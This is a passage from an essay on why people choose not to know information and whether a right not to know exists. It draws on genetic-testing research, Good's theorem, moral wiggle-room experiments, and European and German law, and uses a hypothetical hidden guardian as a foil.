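People who test positive for a cancer gene generally use the information. Mutations in the BRCA genes greatly raise a person's risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and a woman who has one can be screened more often or have her ovaries removed before a cancer develops. In the research that Oster and colleagues review, people had more screening after a positive result, while a negative result made no difference. Untested women with a family history had their ovaries removed about as often as women who had tested negative.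 So even when the information might save their lives, untested people tend to act as though they had received good news, much as they did in PHAROS.

Where people can act on the result, ignorance can also harm others. In the herpes experiment, 76% of the participants who said they would like to know their status said one reason was to avoid accidentally infecting someone else. About a third of those who said they would rather not know did not want to feel responsible if other people caught the virus.

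### Fear of bad news

Fear of distress was the most common reason for preferring not to know in the herpes experiment. Ganguly and Tasoff asked participants directly whether they would like to know if they had either virus. Of the 33 who said no, 21 said that a positive result would cause them unnecessary stress or anxiety. According to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026), people at risk of Huntington's who decline the test also often fear a bad result or worry about what it would mean for their children.

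But uncertainty can be distressing too. Baig and colleagues examined the reasons 4,743 people gave for taking the Huntington's test and found that 70.5% wanted to reduce their uncertainty, while only 9.6% mentioned the hope of future treatments. So people at risk differ in whether they dread the answer more than not knowing. Even a positive result leaves some uncertainty, because it doesn't show when the disease will start.

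People may also overestimate the psychological effects of an HIV diagnosis, according to research Thornton cites. If this mistake is common, some refusals are partly based on it. That would be a problem for the endorsement claim, because an informed public would know how people usually cope with bad news and might be less inclined to avoid it.

This doesn't show that everyone would be happier knowing. The 2024 study *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* notes that researchers have largely ignored the wellbeing of at-risk people who stay untested, partly because these people may have little contact with health services. To judge whether someone was right to refuse a test, we would need to know how similar people fare without it, as well as how others fare after bad news.

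### How well do people's answers match their choices?

The herpes experiment allows an unusually direct comparison because the same people made a choice about $10 and said whether they would like to know their status. The numbers below follow from the percentages Ganguly and Tasoff report for the 193 people who answered the question.

| | Gave up $10 to avoid at least one test | Did not |
|---|---|---|
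| Said they would like to know | 15 | 145 |
| Said they would rather not know | 10 | 23 |

A poll of this group would have predicted fairly well how many people would avoid a test, but it would have predicted badly which people would. About 17% said they would rather not know, and about 13% gave up money to avoid at least one test. Yet most of those who gave up money had said they would like to know, and most of those who said they would rather not know gave up none. Some of the people who gave up none may have had a real but mild preference for ignorance, which $10 was enough to outweigh. The 15 people who said they wanted the information but gave up $10 to avoid it are harder to explain, though perhaps they wanted to know in principle but not that day.

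Hypothetical answers can be wrong in either direction. People at risk of genetic diseases say they want tests that most of them then don't take, and some people who say they would rather not know about a virus will agree to find out for $10. It is therefore difficult to correct a survey by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. If a poll found that most people would rather not know about a hidden guardian, we could not tell from these studies whether the true share was higher or lower.

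The preference not to know is most stable among people who face a grave and incurable disease and still feel well. In other cases, ten cents, a shorter walk or a faster test can change what people do. Even with Huntington's, many people want the test once they have symptoms, and they can still get it because they know it exists and where to find it. People living under a hidden guardian would not have that option. If they came to suspect that something was steering events and wanted to know whether it was true, the guardian would still be hiding from them, even though they no longer preferred ignorance.

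## Why do people choose ignorance, and can it be rational?

A free test result seems worth accepting because it might help a person plan, and if it doesn't, she can carry on as before. The statistician I. J. Good turned this argument into a theorem in 1967. People who want to explain deliberate ignorance, or defend it as rational, usually start from an assumption in the theorem that real people don't always meet.

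As Torsell explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A gambler who knows only that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse can work out a probability that it will win. A gambler who knows much more about the race will get a different number, and each may be correct given what that gambler knows. Ayer's puzzle was why it is better to bet on the fuller evidence. Good answered that fuller evidence leads to better decisions on average. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument in print in 1931.

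### Good's theorem

The theorem is about a person who maximises expected utility. For each thing she could do, she multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She then does whatever has the highest total. She can choose now among the acts A₁, A₂ and so on, or she can first make a free observation, such as reading a test result, and choose afterwards. Let P(Eₖ) be the probability that she observes the result Eₖ, and U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) the expected utility of the act Aⱼ given that result. Then her options are worth:

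Choosing now: maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) U(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

Learning first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ U(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

Here Σₖ means summing over the possible results, and maxⱼ means taking the act with the highest value. If she chooses now, she has to pick one act to cover every result, but if she learns first, she can pick the best act for each result or still pick the act she would have chosen anyway. So learning first is never worth less, and it is worth the same only when a single act would be best whatever the result.

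Suppose a person has a 50% chance of being ill, and she can either prepare for illness or carry on as normal.

| | If healthy | If ill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Without a test, she should prepare, which gives her 60. With a test, she can carry on if she is healthy and prepare if she is ill, which gives her an average of 80. The test is therefore worth 20 to her.

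Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem's proof relies on several assumptions. Learning the answer must not change how good each act would be. The person must revise her beliefs correctly afterwards and then choose the best act. Getting the information must also have no drawbacks of its own, such as a fee, fear or embarrassment.

### When the news itself hurts

Suppose that learning she is ill would cause the same person distress equal to a loss of 50, on top of anything the illness does to her. With the test, she now gets 100 if she is healthy and 10 if she is ill, an average of 55. Without it she still gets 60, so she does better not to know. The test still gains her an average of 20 through better decisions, but she has a 50% chance of bad news, so distress lowers her average by half its size. She is therefore better off not knowing whenever the distress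 exceeds 40.

Economists use the term "belief-based utility" for the idea that people value some beliefs for how they feel as well as for what they help them do. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein discussed many theories of this kind in their 2017 review of information avoidance. Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2020 that people decide whether to find something out by considering whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will help them understand the world. If they are right, people might want to know who runs the world even if the answer were unpleasant and they couldn't act on it.

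A person who dislikes the thought of illness has a reason to prefer ignorance only if bad news would hurt her more than good news would please her. Suppose her peace of mind rises and falls in proportion to her estimated chance of being healthy, which is 50% before the test. The test is equally likely to move that chance to 100% or to 0%, so on average her peace of mind stays the same. If she finds the uncertainty itself distressing, as many people who take the Huntington's test do, she has a reason to find out.

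The example also suggests why people might avoid information more when they can't act on it. If the person had no way to prepare, the result wouldn't change her decisions, so she would have reason to refuse the test if she expected even slightly more distress from bad news than relief from good news. This was roughly Watson's position on Alzheimer's.

But the person who refuses the test gets 60 only if she prepares. If she refuses it and lives as though she were healthy, she gets 50 on average, which is less than the 55 she would get by taking the test and suffering all the distress. Most untested people in the Huntington's research behaved as though they were healthy. Perhaps they enjoyed their optimism enough to make up for it, which in this example would require it to be worth more than 5. Someone who refuses a test because the news would hurt has a good defence only if she plans sensibly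 without it, or benefits enough from not planning to make up the difference.

She also has to be roughly right about how much the news would hurt. If she expects distress of 50 but would suffer only 30, the test is worth 65 and she should take it.

### Suspense, and a benefactor who relies on ignorance

Information can also spoil something without being bad news. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel because she likes the suspense, and she doesn't mind who the villain turns out to be. She could read a plot summary first, but it would reveal the villain, and she would then prefer the biography. So she is better off choosing without the information.

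A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that reading a novel to discover the villain and reading one whose villain you already know are different acts. On that view, the summary takes away one of the reader's options, so the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes she has the same options whether or not she learns the villain's identity beforehand. On either description, it is reasonable to ask a friend not to give away a football score.

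Another of Schwarz's cases is closer to the hidden guardian. A psychologist has worked out how you tend to choose when you have no evidence. She has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she expects you to take, and nothing in the other. If you just choose, you can expect to get the dollar. Now someone who has seen inside, without the psychologist's knowledge, offers you a note that names the right box. You are 90% confident that the note is accurate. If you read it you will follow it, so you can expect only 90 cents, and you do better to leave it unread. (Schwarz assumes causal decision theory here, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about.)

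A defender of the guardian could say that humanity is in a similar position, because a benefactor has arranged the world around what people will do while unaware of the benefactor. But in Schwarz's case, you refuse the note because you know about the psychologist. The note is also a threat only because the psychologist didn't plan for it. An essentially all-knowing guardian could predict what informed people would do and plan for that instead.

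### Keeping facts from a weaker self

Good's theorem also assumes that people choose well once informed, and someone who expects to give in to temptation can't rely on that. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that such a person may be better off staying ignorant, even if the information is free and causes no distress.

For example, a woman who is trying not to smoke might get 10 units of pleasure from smoking now and suffer either 12 or 36 units of harm later, with equal chances. The harm outweighs the pleasure in both cases, and when she is calm she knows it. When she is tempted, though, she counts future harm at only half its size. If she doesn't know how large the harm will be, she expects 24 on average, counts it as 12, and doesn't smoke. If she learns that it will be 12, she counts it as 6 and smokes, which leaves her 2 units worse off. If she learns that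 it will be 36, she doesn't smoke, just as before, so the information can only make things worse for her.

People may also choose ignorance to make themselves generous. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews experiments in which some participants avoided learning what they themselves stood to gain, in order to commit themselves to helping others. Grossman and Hua call this behavior rare and fragile, because it often disappears after small changes in wording or incentives.

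In all these cases people decide for themselves which facts would tempt them. A defender of the guardian might say that people who knew of it would become lazy or reckless, and are better off without the temptation. That may be true, but then the guardian has judged their self-control for them.

### Avoiding regret

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero have a different theory, which covers both dread and suspense. They suggest that people imagine the most they might regret finding out and the most they might regret not finding out, then choose the option with the smaller regret. Decision theorists call this the minimax-regret rule.

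They illustrate it with the question of when you will die. Each possible answer has a value relative to staying ignorant, which counts as zero. Learning that you will die young might help you plan your remaining years, but it would also frighten you, so its value is the benefit from planning minus the harm from the fear. For a 50-year-old, they suggest values of −50 for a short life, 0 for a life of about average length and +20 for a long one.

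| | Short life | About average | Long life | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of knowing | −50 | 0 | +20 | |
| Regret from knowing | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Regret from not knowing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If the person finds out, at worst he learns he will die soon and wishes he hadn't asked, whereas if he doesn't, at worst he misses some good news. The first regret is larger, so he chooses ignorance. A 20-year-old might care less about the difference, with values of −10, 0 and +10, and would then be indifferent to finding out. The psychologists therefore predict that people's desire to know weakens as an event gets closer. This is surprising because people usually become more curious about a question as it becomes more relevant to them.

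This rule doesn't use probabilities. If all three answers were equally likely, the average value of knowing would be −10, and someone who maximised expected utility would also decline. But if the 50-year-old had only a 5% chance of a short life and a 50% chance of a long one, knowing would be worth +7.5 on average, and he would still decline under the rule. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero defend the rule for cases where probabilities are hard to estimate or change over time, such as the chance that a marriage will end in divorce. This defence is weaker when people know the odds, as they do when a parent has Huntington's disease.

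There is some evidence that many people avoid regret by choosing the option that spares them from learning what they missed. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite experiments by Marcel Zeelenberg in which people chose between a safer and a riskier gamble. When they would learn only how the safer gamble turned out, 70% chose it. When they would learn only how the riskier one turned out, 60% chose the riskier one.

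In the German and Spanish surveys, people who preferred not to know were also more averse to risk and more likely to buy life and legal insurance, as the theory predicts. But other theories could also explain these correlations. For example, an anxious person might buy insurance and avoid bad news without thinking about regret. The psychologists did not ask people how much they valued each possible answer, so they could not check whether the rule predicts individual choices.

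Their theory also requires that the person eventually learn the answer. Someone who never learns of a hidden guardian can't regret having been unaware of it, so the theory as it stands doesn't cover her.

### Ignorance as an excuse

In most of the cases so far, people stay ignorant to protect themselves or their plans. People also avoid learning how their choices affect others, which can make it easier to be selfish.

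*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) describes the standard experiment. Each participant chooses between two options, A and B, which determine both his own payment and another person's. He can see what he would get from each option, but the other person's payment is hidden and equally likely to be either of two amounts.

| | Participant gets | Other person gets, if their interests conflict | Other person gets, if their interests agree |
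|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Participants can click a button to find out, at no cost, which situation they are in. Grossman and Hua report that 44% chose without clicking. Participants who could leave the consequences uncertain were significantly less generous than others who knew from the start that their interests conflicted.

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) repeated the study under double-blind conditions, with controls for other explanations, and confirmed the result. This makes it less likely that people were just performing for the experimenters.

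Linh Vu and colleagues then pooled studies of this kind in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Of these participants, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu explains that 55% of people chose altruistically when they knew the consequences from the start, compared with 39% when they could choose whether to know. According to the British Psychological Society, eight of the 22 articles in the meta-analysis were unpublished. This makes it less likely that the result comes from journals' preference for striking findings.

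#### How much of it is an excuse?

Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to get the information were 7 percentage points more likely to be altruistic than people who got it automatically. Vu argues that if people had skipped the button only because they were distracted or confused, those who clicked it would have been no more altruistic than anyone else. But in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, the researchers admit that some people may have skipped the button by accident.

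The 7-point gap doesn't settle the matter, because selfish people who would take the $6 whatever happened to the other person have no reason to click and don't need an excuse. Moral wiggle room best describes people who would share if they knew, and who avoid knowing so that they don't have to.

Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, raise another problem. If a participant doesn't click, the other person gets $3 on average from either option, but the participant gets $1 more from A. Participants who stay ignorant therefore have good reason to choose A, even if they didn't click because they weren't paying attention. So the fall in generosity can't show by itself why people chose not to know.

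To separate the motives, the researchers gave the same people several versions of the task, some with all payments visible and some with a button that revealed the hidden ones. In one version, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities, so they had no selfish interest to excuse but still had to weigh fairness against the total amount given. In a third, one option was plainly better for the charities, so participants had neither a selfish interest to excuse nor a difficult decision to avoid.

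About 23% stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, 20% when they had to weigh one charity against another, and 13% when there was no difficult decision. Of those who stayed ignorant with their own money at stake, only about 21% did so in that version alone and also switched from a generous choice to a selfish one when they could avoid knowing. About a third ignored the information in every version, which looks more like inattention. Another 19% seemed to be avoiding hard choices.

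These shares are rough because Tho Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from patterns of behaviour. Their participants also ignored the information much less often than those in the original experiment, partly because they ignored it less in later rounds. Still, the results suggest that not all of the 40% in the meta-analysis were looking for an excuse.

How researchers present the choice also matters. Grossman and Hua report that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. In one experiment, the share fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to know, and fell further when they would get the information unless they declined it. People seem more willing to accept ignorance as the default than to ask for it. A hidden guardian would make ignorance the default for everyone, so people's not looking for the guardian would be weak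 evidence that they would have asked it to hide.

### Mistrust

Some people turn down information because they don't trust its source. This may be why, in the medical studies, people with less trust were more likely to avoid information. Hicks et al. argue that researchers too often assume the avoided information is true and useful. Government messages can be outdated, incomplete or contradictory, and even supportive friends can pass on bad health advice.

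Good's theorem can still hold when someone mistrusts a source. If the person in the testing example knew that a test was no better than a coin toss, she could ignore the result, prepare as before and still get 60. But if she couldn't help believing it, she would carry on whenever it indicated that she was healthy, and it would be wrong half the time, so her average would fall to 55. Someone who can't judge how reliable a source is, and knows that it might sway her anyway, can therefore reasonably refuse to listen.

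### Which motives deserve respect?

People may avoid the same information for different reasons, and one person can have several. In the herpes experiment, the reasons included fear of distress and the wish to avoid responsibility. Respecting someone's choice not to know can mean not forcing the information on her, excusing what she does in ignorance, or treating her choice as a reason to hide more from her. Her motive affects how far each is justified.

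People who want to protect their peace of mind have the strongest claim to be left alone. They suffer most of any harm from their ignorance, and they usually know better than anyone else what they can cope with. If they overestimate how bad the news would feel, a doctor can tell them so and let them decide. Their claim weakens when other people need the information. Watson could reasonably refuse his APOE result, but a man who might pass on a virus can't consider only his own peace of mind.

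Choosing not to know for the sake of suspense or self-control deserves similar respect, because the person is protecting something she values or carrying out her own plan. A friend who keeps quiet about the football score is doing what she asked. The friend's decision is harder if she asks for silence and later demands the answer. The friend may be right to hold her to her request for a while if she made it to guard against a temptation, but if she only wanted suspense, the reason for keeping quiet ends when she no longer wants it.

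Ignorance can also protect other people. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero give the example of double-blind experiments, in which scientists arrange not to know certain facts so that their hopes won't bias the results. Besides respecting the scientists' choice not to know, other people may be entitled to expect it. The scientists know that the experiment is blind and why, and they can look at the hidden details when it is over.

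Ignorance that evades responsibility has a much weaker claim. In the wiggle-room experiment, the other person may get $1 instead of $5 because the participant didn't click a button. The participant can hardly complain if someone tells him what his choice does, and his ignorance doesn't fully excuse him, since he could have ended it so easily. Similarly, if the hidden guardian's interventions helped most people by harming a few, those who benefited might prefer not to know. But their preference would not justify hiding the harm, least of all from the people who suffered it.

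People who refuse information out of mistrust are entitled not to have it pushed on them, but many would want it from a source they could rely on. The appropriate response is to give them a more reliable source or a way to check what they are told.

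## What is the right not to know, and what justifies it?

A person's reasons for declining information about her health mostly don't matter in law. A patient who refuses a genetic result doesn't have to say whether she fears it, wants to keep some suspense in her life or distrusts the laboratory, and doctors should normally respect her refusal whatever her reason. The idea of a right not to know is fairly new. Berkman, in *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, finds that it first appeared in academic writing in the 1970s and 1980s and gained little ground until the 1990s. Two international agreements included it in 1997.

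### The legal texts

Under Article 5(c) of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), others "should" respect each individual's right to decide "whether or not to be informed of the results of genetic examination" and of their consequences. UNESCO's member states adopted the declaration unanimously, but it is not a treaty, and UNESCO describes their undertaking as a "moral commitment". Article 9 allows limits to consent and confidentiality only by law and for compelling reasons. It doesn't mention the right not to know, so it is unclear whether the same test applies to overriding a person's refusal to be informed.

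The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, went further in the same year with its *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, often called the Oviedo Convention. This treaty binds the states that ratify it, which Germany and the United Kingdom have not done. Under Article 10(2), everyone has a right to know any information collected about their health, but "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". This covers scans and blood tests as well as genes. The *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), which is not an authoritative interpretation, gives the example of a patient whose consent to the removal of a cyst is valid even though he doesn't want to know what kind of cyst it is.

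Article 10(3) lets national law restrict both the right to know and the right not to know in exceptional cases, in the patient's interests. The Council of Europe has two different situations in mind. A doctor might withhold a fatal prognosis because hearing it at once would make the patient seriously worse. A doctor might also tell a patient something she has declined to hear, because she is predisposed to a disease and can protect herself only if she knows. Article 26 also allows restrictions that protect other people, for instance when a patient has a disease she could pass on.

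The exception for a fatal prognosis is an exception to the right to know, and it doesn't depend on anyone preferring not to know. It might still interest a defender of the hidden guardian, because a doctor who relies on it conceals something for the patient's good without her agreement. But the Council of Europe expects national law to define the exception, with courts supervising doctors where appropriate.

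Germany has more detailed rules in the Bundestag's *Human Genetic Examination Act* (2009), usually known in English as the Genetic Diagnostics Act. Before a genetic test, the patient must give the responsible doctor her express written consent. Under section 8(1), that consent includes her decision on how much to test for and whether the doctor should tell her the result or destroy it. A laboratory may not analyse her sample without proof of consent. She can revoke her consent at any time, orally or in writing, and the doctor must then inform the laboratory without delay. *The right not to know*, by the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), derives both this right and the right to know from "informational self-determination", a person's control over information about herself.

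| | UNESCO declaration | Council of Europe convention | Bundestag act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | Each individual | Everyone | The person who takes the test |
| Against whom | Not specified, though states undertook to promote it | States that ratify, and through their laws mainly doctors | The responsible doctor and the laboratory |
| About what | Genetic results and their consequences | Any information collected about one's health | Results of medical genetic tests, but not of research |
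| How a person uses it | By deciding | By expressing a wish | By written consent before the test |
| What limits it | Possibly laws made for compelling reasons | Laws for exceptional cases, in the patient's interests or to protect others | The act does not cover criminal investigations or infection control |

All three texts concern information about the person who declines it. None of them requires that person to remain ignorant, and the Convention also grants a right to know the same information.

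### How far the right reaches in practice

A German case shows that one person can't claim another's right not to know. In 2011 a senior psychiatrist diagnosed Huntington's disease in a divorced man and, with his permission, told his former wife, the mother of his children. She became depressed and sued. Thissen reports in *Arzt haftet nicht für psychische Folgen der Diagnosemitteilung an die Ehefrau* that Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against her in 2014. The children might have a right not to know their genetic predisposition, but the mother could not assert it for herself, because the diagnosis revealed nothing about her genes. The court regarded learning of a relative's serious illness as one of the ordinary risks of life.

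In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*, which the English High Court decided in 2020, a woman sued because doctors had not told her that her father had Huntington's disease. They had diagnosed him in 2009, while he was detained in hospital for killing her mother, and he refused to let them tell his daughters. The woman was pregnant at the time. She learned of the diagnosis by accident after the birth and later tested positive herself. She said that if she had known in time, she would have taken the test and ended the pregnancy. The judge held that the trust that had provided her and her father with family therapy owed her a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality. She still lost, because responsible doctors could reasonably have decided to keep his secret, and because the judge was not persuaded that she would have ended the pregnancy.

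One woman sued because a doctor told her and the other because doctors didn't, and neither won. The English case is more about confidentiality than the right not to know, but it shows how hard that right is to apply to someone who has made no choice. The daughter didn't know she was at risk, so she had never declined to hear about it, and the doctors could hardly have asked whether she wanted to know without telling her most of it.

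Genetic tests can produce secondary findings, such as a cancer risk that turns up in a test for another illness. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), the professional body for medical geneticists in the United States, recommended that laboratories actively look for a minimum list of variants that are very likely to cause disease and that doctors can do something about. It also advised against asking patients whether they wanted the results. Its working group argued that when doctors can intervene against a serious risk, they have a duty to warn the patient about it.

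Berkman recounts that most bioethicists who responded were very critical. One group called the recommendation "paternalistic overreach". In 2014 the college gave way and said that patients should be able to opt out before their sample is analysed. It has lengthened its list several times since, and kept the opt-out in a 2021 policy statement. Patients can again choose not to know, but they will get the information unless they refuse it. Experiments on ignorance suggest that this default matters, because people are less likely to stay ignorant when they have to ask not to be told.

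### Autonomy or privacy?

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about why people should have this right. The bioethicist Roberto Andorno defended it in 2004 by appealing to autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life. His example, as Davies (2020) retells it, is Peter, who takes part in a study and chooses not to learn whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease. Andorno argues that people like Peter have a legitimate interest in avoiding serious psychological harm, and that letting them choose ignorance adds to their autonomy. He doesn't think the right is absolute, and would allow disclosure when necessary to prevent serious harm to someone else.

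The right not to know, as Andorno describes it, protects a choice, so a person has it only after making that choice. He says that nobody may presume it on another person's behalf and that the person has to "activate" it explicitly. Peter has done so, but a participant who has said nothing either way doesn't have the right, however much he might dislike the news.

The legal scholar Graeme Laurie replied that autonomy can't resolve some of the harder cases, and that privacy is a better basis. In his view, people are entitled to some psychological privacy, which others can invade by giving them unwarranted information about themselves, much as they can invade physical privacy by walking in uninvited. Laurie agrees with Andorno that doctors should respect a known wish not to know. But he thinks a person also has some protection from unwanted news before she has said anything about it, just as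 an uninvited visitor can intrude on someone who never forbade visitors.

This protection is only a presumption. As Berkman explains, Laurie thinks whoever holds the information should consider whether the condition can be cured or treated, how severe it is and how likely it is to develop. A strong enough case for disclosure outweighs the intrusion.

The two accounts differ most over people who don't know there is anything to decline. Suppose a woman has lost touch with her father, and doctors find that he has an incurable inherited disease she has never heard of. On Andorno's account, she has no right not to know yet, because she has made no choice. The doctors may have other reasons to say nothing, such as her father's confidentiality, but they can't claim to be respecting her wishes. On Laurie's account, they do have a reason that concerns her, because she is living without this knowledge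 and they would need to justify disturbing that.

A defender of the hidden guardian will therefore prefer Laurie's account, because only that one of the two could protect people's ignorance of something they have never thought about. But if the woman hasn't chosen, someone else has to judge whether the news would do her more harm than good. Her ignorance is not deliberate in the sense that psychologists use, so evidence about how many people choose ignorance can at most help whoever is judging to guess what she would want. Laurie's presumption covers information about the person herself, and whether anything like it extends to facts about who governs is a separate question.

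Andorno and Laurie both consider a register in which people could record refusals in advance. It would leave fewer people whose wishes are unknown, but its entries would be answers to hypothetical questions, which poorly predict what a particular person chooses when the result is real.

### Does autonomy require information?

Several philosophers think that autonomy counts against a right not to know, rather than for it as Andorno argues. David Ost made this argument in 1984 against all refusals of medical information. *From a Right to a Preference* (Dive, 2021) sets out his reasoning, roughly as follows.

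1. A person has to be rational to be autonomous.
2. It is irrational to refuse relevant information.
3. So a person who refuses relevant information is not autonomous.
4. Only autonomous people have rights.
5. So a person who refuses relevant information has no right to refuse it.

The second premise is not true in general, because bad news can hurt a person more than it helps her. The argument also seems to imply that people lose their rights whenever they make an irrational decision, which is too strong a conclusion.

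Rosamond Rhodes reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that autonomy brings duties. She compares someone who refuses significant genetic information to a driver who chooses to wear a blindfold. She argues that if autonomy entitles me to set my own course, it can't also entitle me not to set it. The comparison fits a man who might infect his partners, but it is unfair to Watson. A blindfolded driver endangers others, and it is hard to see whom Watson put at risk by not reading one gene. He also set his own course, at least on that question, by considering whether to know and deciding against it.

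John Harris and Kirsty Keywood put the objection more carefully in 2001. They accept that people can autonomously limit their future choices, for example by joining the army or a religious order. Ignorance is different, they say, because people need information to make any rational plan. Someone who doesn't know that she has five years to live rather than twenty-five will have the wrong priorities, and some of her plans will be self-defeating. Telling her may violate her liberty but not her autonomy, since she needs the information to be autonomous.

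Harris and Keywood also describe a man whose doctor has learned, from a blood test done by mistake, that he is HIV positive. The man doesn't want to know his status, and he wants to go on having unprotected sex with several partners, but he also doesn't want to harm them. By staying ignorant, he defeats his aim of not harming them. The example is convincing mainly because he already has an aim that depends on his status. It is less relevant to someone who could pursue the same aims whatever the result.

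#### Bortolotti's reply

In *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, the philosopher Bortolotti (2012) answers what she calls the incoherence objection, the charge that nobody can use autonomy to defend a choice that undermines it. She agrees with Harris and Keywood that the point of autonomy is to be the author of one's own life, but she denies that this requires genetic information.

Bortolotti imagines a woman, Gina, who learns that a medical condition has made her infertile and starts saving for treatment. If Gina had never found out, her plan to have children would have been less likely to succeed, but it would still have been her own. If she instead planned to become a mother only because everyone around her expected it, and would see this if she examined her wishes more closely, her ignorance of her motive would mean that the plan wasn't really hers. So for their choices to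 be their own, people need to know their beliefs, desires and values, and the outside influences on them. A fact about their genes usually affects only whether their plans will work.

The same applies to Huntington's disease. In another of Bortolotti's examples, George wants to take the test so that he can prepare, while his father Francis would rather not have his long-term plans shaped by fear. Both are deciding how to live. Bortolotti points out that people don't normally know when they will die, so if autonomy required that knowledge, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

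This seems right, and it is enough to rebut the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that refusing is wise. The untested people in the Huntington's research mostly planned as if they were healthy, and on Bortolotti's account those plans were their own but rested on a mistake. She also doesn't claim to have established a right, and she agrees with Harris and Keywood that a choice not to know should not automatically override everything else. Her distinction supports the hidden guardian less than it supports Francis, because a guardian that steered people's lives might be one of the outside influences they would need to know about.

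Others dispute Harris and Keywood's idea of autonomy. Matti Häyry and Tuija Takala, whom Bortolotti cites, point out that ignorance conflicts with autonomy only if autonomy means deciding on the best information available, rather than on whatever grounds one likes so long as nobody else suffers. Dryla (2012), in *Prawo do niewiedzy a autonomia*, argues that autonomy as Harris and Keywood define it can't be the supreme value of medical ethics. If so, doctors could sometimes have good reason to respect a patient's refusal to know, even if it made the patient less autonomous in that sense.

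### Should doctors override a refusal that could be fatal?

Berkman wants to abandon a strong right not to know. He describes a patient who has her genome sequenced because of a suspected rare disorder and ticks a box to decline any other findings. Her doctors discover a high genetic risk of hereditary nonpolyposis colon cancer. This cancer is treatable if found early but nearly always fatal if found late, and ordinary colonoscopies often miss it. If her doctors respect her choice, she may die of a cancer they knew she was at risk of and could have helped her prevent.

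Berkman proposes returning such results by default, without asking patients whether they want them. He limits this to "high-value" information, which must meet three conditions. Medical action must be able to prevent or reduce death or serious illness, there must be strong evidence that the variant causes a significant risk, and the disease must be serious. Huntington's disease doesn't qualify because there is no medical action to take, and asthma doesn't because it is less severe. He has in mind roughly the findings on the ACMG list.

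Critics object on both practical and moral grounds. Much of the evidence about these variants comes from families in which many people have fallen ill. The risk may be lower in families with no history of the disease, so some patients might have surgery or repeated scans for a cancer they would never have developed. Unwanted results can also cause anxiety and expose people to stigma or discrimination. Defenders of the right argue that telling a patient against her will might harm her, while staying silent doesn't, because she had the variant anyway.

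Berkman thinks the benefits outweigh these risks, and he is probably right about the health of the patient with the cancer gene. The argument that silence does no harm is rather weak, because a doctor who could save a patient with one sentence bears some responsibility for not saying it. It is harder to justify never asking the patient whether she wants to know. A clinic that asks first can explain what kinds of finding are on the list and that knowing about some of them could save her life, and a patient who ticked the box without thinking might change her mind. A patient who still refuses has made a serious decision about her own body, and doctors generally let patients make such decisions, even when they refuse treatment that would keep them alive.

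The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both can agree that a person's claim not to know is strongest when they can do least with the information. Berkman does not challenge Watson's refusal, because it concerned an incurable disease. The Council of Europe already accepts that national law may let doctors tell a patient about a predisposition if that is the only way she can protect herself.

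### A right, or only a preference?

Dive argues that people who speak of a "right" not to know have confused the debate. Different writers use the phrase for different things, rest it on different ideas of autonomy, and treat it as equal and opposite to the right to know. She thinks the two are not equal, and that a patient's wish not to know is better described as a preference, which doctors should weigh against other considerations, such as how the information would help the patient live by their own values.

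Dive finds a logical mistake in one well-known defence of the right not to know. Takala argued in 1999 that nobody has a duty to know their genetic information, partly because there are practical ways to help relatives without telling the patient. She concluded that people have a right to remain ignorant. This doesn't follow, because although a duty to know would rule out a right to ignorance, people could have no such duty and still lack the right, just as I have neither a duty nor a right to sit in the front row at the theatre.

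Dive's objection to Takala's inference is sound, but another argument might still establish the right. The difference between a right and a preference is also smaller than it first appears, because hardly anyone thinks this right is absolute. They differ mainly in who has to justify what. If Watson had a right not to know his APOE result, the company needed a strong reason to tell him. If he had only a preference, the company could have weighed it against anything else it thought relevant, though it would probably have decided the same way because the disease is incurable.

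In *The right not to know and the obligation to know* (2020), the philosopher Ben Davies argues that a patient can have a moral obligation to learn something and still have a right that her doctor not tell her. This offers a way to keep the right while accepting much of what its critics say. For instance, she might refuse to hear about a treatable condition, let it get worse, and then need much more expensive care from a public health service. If she had no good reason to refuse, she has wronged the other people who pay for that care, but it doesn't follow that her doctor may force her to listen.

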